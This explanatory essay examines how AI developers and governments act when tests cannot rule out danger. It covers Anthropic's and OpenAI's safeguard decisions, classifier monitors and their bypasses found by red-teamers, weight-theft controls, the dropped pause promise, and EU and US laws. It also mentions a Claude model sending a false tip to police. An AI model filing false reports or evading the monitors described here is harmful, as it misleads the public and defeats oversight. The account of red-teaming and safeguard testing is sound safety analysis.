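If a country slows down its own AI companies, foreign companies may overtake them. Casper and colleagues quote Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress, who warned in 2024 that SB 1047 could have unintended consequences for American competitiveness. Companies make the same argument about one another. If a careful developer delays a model by six months and a careless one doesn't, the public may end up using the careless developer's model.

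Suppose two companies each have a 2% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe. If one takes precautions that cut its own risk to 0.5%, the combined risk falls from about 4% to about 2.5%, even if its rival changes nothing. The precautions would backfire only if they made the rival more dangerous. For example, if the rival took shortcuts to win the market and its risk rose to 4%, the combined risk would be about 4.5%, higher than before. The existence of rivals is therefore not enough to support the objection without evidence of how they respond.

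In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race in which each team can gain speed by skimping on safety. They found that adding more teams could increase the danger. Letting teams know how capable their rivals were could also increase it, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a reason to take a bigger risk. In this model, each team acts sensibly in its own interest, but all of them would be better off with a rule that applied to everyone.

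A national law can require every company in a country to do the same tests, so that a company loses far fewer customers than it would by testing alone. The law can also cover foreign companies that want to sell there, which gives a country with a large market some influence over developers elsewhere. It can't control what a foreign company or army does in its own country.

How far a country would fall behind also depends on which precaution it takes. An incident report takes someone a few days and is unlikely to decide a technological race, whereas a two-year halt could. Bommasani and colleagues add that a reputation for safety can help a country sell its technology, and that serious failures could damage trust in American AI abroad. This argument is plausible for failures that customers can see, such as a model deleting their files, but less reliable for rare catastrophes, because a carelessly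 built product may sell well for years before anything goes wrong.

The objection is strongest against a long halt by one country acting alone. Russell proposes an international agreement in response. He argues that every government wants AI to remain safe and under human control, and cites the treaties on nuclear safety and on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined, so a country could not easily profit by staying out. An agreement on AI would be harder to enforce, because inspectors can measure CFCs in the air but can't detect from a distance what is being trained in a data centre. Governments would have to inspect one another's data centres or track the specialised chips inside them, and trust that the others were not hiding any.

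## What do companies and governments do when they cannot rule out danger?

In May and July 2025 respectively, Anthropic and OpenAI each put strict safeguards on a new AI system because their tests had not ruled out that it was dangerous, even though neither company had shown that it was.

Some AI developers' safety policies have contained what we can call a "cannot rule out" trigger, which requires the developer to add safeguards unless its tests show that a model lacks a particular dangerous ability. Similarly, a cook serving a guest with a nut allergy leaves out an unlabelled sauce unless she can establish that it contains no nuts. When the tests are clear, a rule that covered only proven dangers would give the same result. When they are unclear, the trigger still requires safeguards because it puts the burden of proof on the developer.

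### Anthropic's safety levels

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company promised to apply specific sets of protections, called AI Safety Levels, to models that reached certain levels of ability. Level 2 was the baseline. Level 3 added stronger defences against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, and was meant for models that could significantly help someone with a basic scientific education to make or obtain a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon. Anthropic also had to apply Level 3 to any model that it had not yet shown to be far enough below that threshold.

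The company uses two kinds of test. A rule-out test is fairly easy, so a model that fails it almost certainly lacks the ability. A rule-in test is harder and usually involves human volunteers, so a model that does well on it probably has the ability. The trigger is meant for models that pass the easy tests without clearly passing the hard ones, as many now do.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) reports results for two models the company released together, Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. The table lists some of the biological tests.

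| Test | Anthropic's thresholds | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial (average score with the model divided by score without it) | Acceptable up to 2.8, significant extra risk from 5 | 2.53 | 1.70 |
| First long virology task | Ruled out below 50%, ruled in above 80% | 83% | 55% |
| Second long virology task | Ruled out below 50%, ruled in above 80% | 72% | 63.5% |

In the planning trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the others could also use a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The average score was 25% for people without Claude and 63% for people with Claude Opus 4.

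The ratio of 2.53 was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic decided it was too close to the limit to rule out danger. That was reasonable, because the trial was small and each average had a margin of 13 percentage points either way. At the extremes of those margins, the ratio could have been as low as 1.3 (50 divided by 38), which would mean very little danger, or as high as 6.3 (76 divided by 12), which is above Anthropic's threshold for significant extra risk.

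Other evidence was mixed too. Every participant's plan contained a critical failure. Deloitte's biosecurity staff questioned the models for three days. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon but made mistakes that would have stopped many people. Anthropic did not know how well a written plan predicts success in a laboratory, and the experts it consulted disagreed about how much hands-on skill matters.

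Sonnet 4 also scored between the two thresholds on both virology tasks, yet Anthropic released it at Level 2. The company pointed to the model's lower score in the planning trial and its modest improvement over the previous model. That may well have been the right decision, but it means the trigger was not automatic. An internal team criticised the testers' report, and then the company's Responsible Scaling Officer and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, decided which results counted most.

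### What Level 3 involved

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the safeguards for Opus 4. The main one is a set of classifiers, separate language models that read what users type and what Claude writes, and block a narrow range of harmful information. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also paid outside researchers to look for ways to get around them and searched past conversations for misuse that the classifiers had missed.

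The company used more than 100 security controls to protect the weights. One limits how fast data can leave its secure computers. If a model's weights fill 1,000 gigabytes and the limit is 10 gigabytes a day, a thief would need 100 days to copy them, which gives the company time to notice. The limit slows any thief who has to send the weights over the network, whatever flaw the thief used to get in.

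The safeguards needed a moderate amount of extra computing power, and they sometimes blocked legitimate questions. Anthropic expected these false alarms to affect only a narrow range of users, mostly people whose work resembles what it wanted to prevent. A vaccine researcher, for example, may need to ask about the same virus as a terrorist. Anthropic therefore let organisations apply for exemptions, and checked their identity, security and past behaviour before approving them. It also said it might remove the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 did not need them.

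Anthropic announced all this on 22 May, as Crouse reported in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (2025). Eight days earlier, it had narrowed the range of attackers that its Level 3 security standard covers. According to the change history that Anthropic publishes, the standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, but now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders under a state's control. The company called this a minor revision. It may have been, since few companies can stop a determined spy on their own staff, but the change shows that a developer that writes its own standard can relax it just before having to meet it.

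### ChatGPT agent

ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released on 17 July 2025, can browse the web, run code and use a person's files to carry out long tasks. Under OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model has "High" capability in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) explains that the company had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this but still treated it as High.

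In one test, people with scientific or technical training outside biology took hour-long quizzes about producing anthrax and the plant toxin abrin. They used only a search engine for one quiz, and both a search engine and ChatGPT agent for the other.

| Quiz | Average without the agent | Average with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% | 50.5% |
| Anthrax | 37.8% | 36.9% |

OpenAI designed the trial to detect a large benefit and found none. A smaller benefit could easily have gone unnoticed. A quiz also can't show whether someone who kept using the agent for months would succeed.

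Other tests were less reassuring. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, chose ten very difficult questions that require a thorough search of the scientific literature. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier o3 model averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts each tried the agent for several hours. They thought it could reduce days of research to minutes for someone with laboratory experience, but it gave wrong details that could waste months of a semi-experienced person's time.

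OpenAI also said it was cautious because its previous models had already been close to the High threshold, and a series of improvements that each look minor could push a model over it. This caution is sensible because a company that compares each model only with the one before can miss small increases in risk that add up.

### The price of catching more

OpenAI trained the agent to refuse any request for help with weapons and to avoid giving detailed practical help with research that could also be used to make them. It also added two monitors to every conversation. A fast filter flags anything to do with biology, and a slower reasoning model then checks whether that content is safe to show.

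On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the reasoning model caught 84% of the dangerous material, but about 35% of what it flagged was harmless. OpenAI had chosen to catch more dangerous answers even though this meant blocking some safe ones. Ordinary conversations are easier to classify, so these percentages don't show how often users were wrongly refused. The company planned a less restricted version for vetted researchers in fields such as biodefence.

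Testers found weaknesses before release. The UK's AI Security Institute found seven general ways to get past early versions of the safeguards, and OpenAI fixed all seven. FAR.AI, a research organisation, found three partial weaknesses in 40 hours. It warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the agent while it reasoned and used tools, so defeating that monitoring could remove much of the protection. Even so, FAR.AI found the agent harder to misuse than the other models it had tested in a comparable way.

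OpenAI released its agent with safeguards although it had no definitive evidence of danger. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* praised this decision. Boaz Barak of OpenAI wrote on X that releasing the agent without such protections would have been "deeply irresponsible", as Fortune (2025) reported. The blog post *ChatGPT Agent* objected that OpenAI's security standard was vague and that nobody outside the company could disprove a claim to have met it. OpenAI applied the same safeguards when it released the reasoning version of GPT-5, again without definitive evidence of danger.

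### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

The original Responsible Scaling Policy included a promise much more demanding than filters and exemptions. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, Anthropic had committed to pausing development and release if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. The company removed that commitment when it rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026.

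Anthropic (2026) defended the change partly by citing a "zone of ambiguity". Its models now passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that they were safe, but passing was not strong evidence of danger either. The company had supported a long trial in a real laboratory, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

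Anthropic added its own safeguards despite the ambiguity, but found it harder to persuade other companies and governments to do the same. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would create agreement about the danger. Politicians in the United States were also prioritising economic competition. The strictest protections might be impossible for one company to provide. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that nobody could yet secure a model's weights against the most capable states.

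One executive gave a blunter reason, according to Semafor, saying it made little sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also requires the company to publish non-binding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks from its models. Outside experts must review these reports in some circumstances.

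Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow the company closely saw this as a broken commitment, and that some no longer put any faith in AI companies' safety promises. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. But any company can do that without a policy. The old promise was valuable because it was supposed to apply even when pausing was inconvenient.

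Anthropic's position is consistent in one respect, since a less burdensome precaution needs less evidence to justify it. But more capable models call for more burdensome precautions, so a company that reasons this way may do the least about its most dangerous models.

### Holding back a model that can break into computers

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of a leap in its hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their software. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was unsure how much better the model was at finding flaws.

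Anthropic was responding here to an ability it believed it had observed, so it did not need the "cannot rule out" trigger. The restriction is still an example of a useful delay, because the organisations could repair their software in the meantime. On 9 June the company publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

### A threshold met in advance

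Anthropic's policy also covers AI that speeds up AI research. The company worries that models could help build better models so quickly that safety work falls behind. The current threshold is AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI's abilities improve.

In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached an earlier version of the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. METR (2026) then reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, which METR criticised for its small sample, its wording and the known difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*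 also notes that much of the other evidence was not public.

METR later gained access to Anthropic's internal data. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, it estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought AI's help with research probably explained most of the difference. It also said Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic withheld from publication most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

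On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. According to its filing, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company based this decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. It had not observed the required acceleration from its current models. A day earlier, the company had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

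Acting on an expectation is more cautious than waiting until tests are inconclusive, and it makes sense when safeguards take a long time to build. If a company needs six months to secure its computers but a dangerous model could be ready in three, it has to start securing them before there is anything to test. But outsiders find an expectation even harder to check than a test result. Meeting the threshold under the new policy also did not oblige Anthropic to stop training.

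### The critics and the six-week delay

On 18 November, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signatories accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the abandoned promise to pause. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week.

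Twelve days later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, while the company improved the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted it. He considered six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

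The delay shows that a company can still slow down after dropping a promise to do so. But no outsider could have required Anthropic to delay, and none can stop it from ending the delay early.

Amodei also wants legislation. His proposals, listed in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), include compulsory risk assessments, independent evaluators with the same access as employees, and a speed limit to stop AI from taking over its own improvement. Such a law would also bind Anthropic's American competitors.

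### What must a developer do when it does not know?

Several laws and official documents now cover the most capable models, and campaigners want a stricter rule. The table compares what a developer would do under each if it could not tell whether a model was dangerous.

| Document | Status in December 2026 | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | Assess and reduce the risks of any very large model, unless it can show that the model does not pose them |
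| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Leave a safety margin, and go ahead only if the risk is acceptable |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Follow its own published safety policy |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed, due to take effect in January 2027 | Follow its own published safety policy |
| Joint statement by European advisers | Advice without legal force | Test and supervise more strictly if the use is risky or hard to reverse |
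| Call to prohibit superintelligence | Public petition without legal force | Not build it |

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations to train it. This threshold is crude, but anyone can apply it without understanding how the model works. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but it must supply the evidence. If the European Commission is not persuaded, the developer has to test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents.

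Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The Code refers to the precautionary principle for risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess. Companies that sign it must decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable and leave a margin for error, for example because a test may underestimate what a model can do. The margin resembles an engineer's safety factor, but the Code sets no ratio, so each company chooses its own.

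The Code also deals with who makes these decisions. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a company must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the system works. If different people hold these responsibilities, an executive who wants to launch a product is less likely to be the only judge of whether it is safe, although they would all still work for the same company.

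California's SB 53 leaves more to the developer. Large developers must publish a policy that explains how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for breaking it. A company that puts a "cannot rule out" trigger in its policy therefore has to honour it. But the law doesn't require such a trigger. A company may also change its policy if it publishes the new version with its reasons, so it could drop a promise to pause, as Anthropic did.

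The bill New York's legislators passed in 2025 would have prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after they agreed to replace this ban with rules close to California's. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California for most incidents. Because the law now regulates developers' procedures rather than what they release, the state will learn more about dangerous models but will have no clear power to stop one.

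GovAI notes that the European, Californian and New York rules built on companies' own policies. That made the laws easier to write and follow. It also means legislators adopted much of the companies' view of which dangers matter.

On 16 November 2026, two groups that advise the European Commission, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies and the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, published a joint statement. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* recommends letting lower-risk uses develop more quickly while requiring stronger tests, human oversight and safeguards for uses that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse. Officials can often judge whether a decision can be reversed even when they cannot estimate the chance of harm. The advisers also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI systems independently of the companies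 that make them.

The strictest proposal came in October 2025 from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that people can build it safely and controllably. Signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of deep learning, and Stuart Russell.

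The proposed ban is much narrower than a ban on all AI, since companies could keep selling and improving systems that fall short of superintelligence. However, the call includes no method for measuring scientific consensus or recognising when ordinary development becomes the development of superintelligence. Finkelstein fears that precautionary rules can prolong the ignorance that led to them, and this ban could do the same.

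### Where the trigger is weak

Companies can apply the "cannot rule out" trigger without a theory of a model's goals, so they avoid the hardest problem in predicting AI. Anthropic and OpenAI both asked what a person could do with the model's help, and their filters block instructions for making weapons whatever the model or the user intends.

The trigger protects people only against abilities that somebody has listed as dangerous. Anthropic's filters for Opus 4 began with biological weapons because experts had already described how that harm might happen. Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police required only the ability to fill in a form, which no company would put on such a list. Preventing harms of that kind still requires general limits on what a model can access.

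Better tests would reduce the ambiguity, but perhaps not by much. Suppose the 13-point margins in Anthropic's planning trial were due entirely to the small size of its groups. To cut them to 3 points, the company would need about 19 times as many people, or roughly 170 in each group. If the averages stayed the same, the ratio would then lie between about 2.1 and 3.0, and Anthropic still could not say whether it was below 2.8.

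As models improve, they will pass more of the easy tests, so developers will be unable to rule out danger for almost any new model. That is tolerable if the developer then has to turn on a filter, much as car makers fit seat belts without knowing who will crash. If the developer has to pause instead, the pause will last indefinitely, until someone invents a better test, and the company will have a strong incentive to change the rule.

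Companies facing competition have generally been more willing to keep safeguards that burden them less. Anthropic and OpenAI kept filters that used some computing power and annoyed some biologists, while Anthropic gave up a promise that could have made it fall behind the other leading companies. Investors don't always punish caution, though. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares rose on news of the delay. One rise in a share price is weak evidence, and investors might react differently to a two-year pause.

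Independent evaluators can reduce the problem of companies judging themselves. METR could challenge Anthropic's conclusions because it saw internal data, but it had no power to delay a model. Of the rules now in force, the European ones come closest to requiring a developer to hold back a model because its tests were inconclusive, but the developer is still the first to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.
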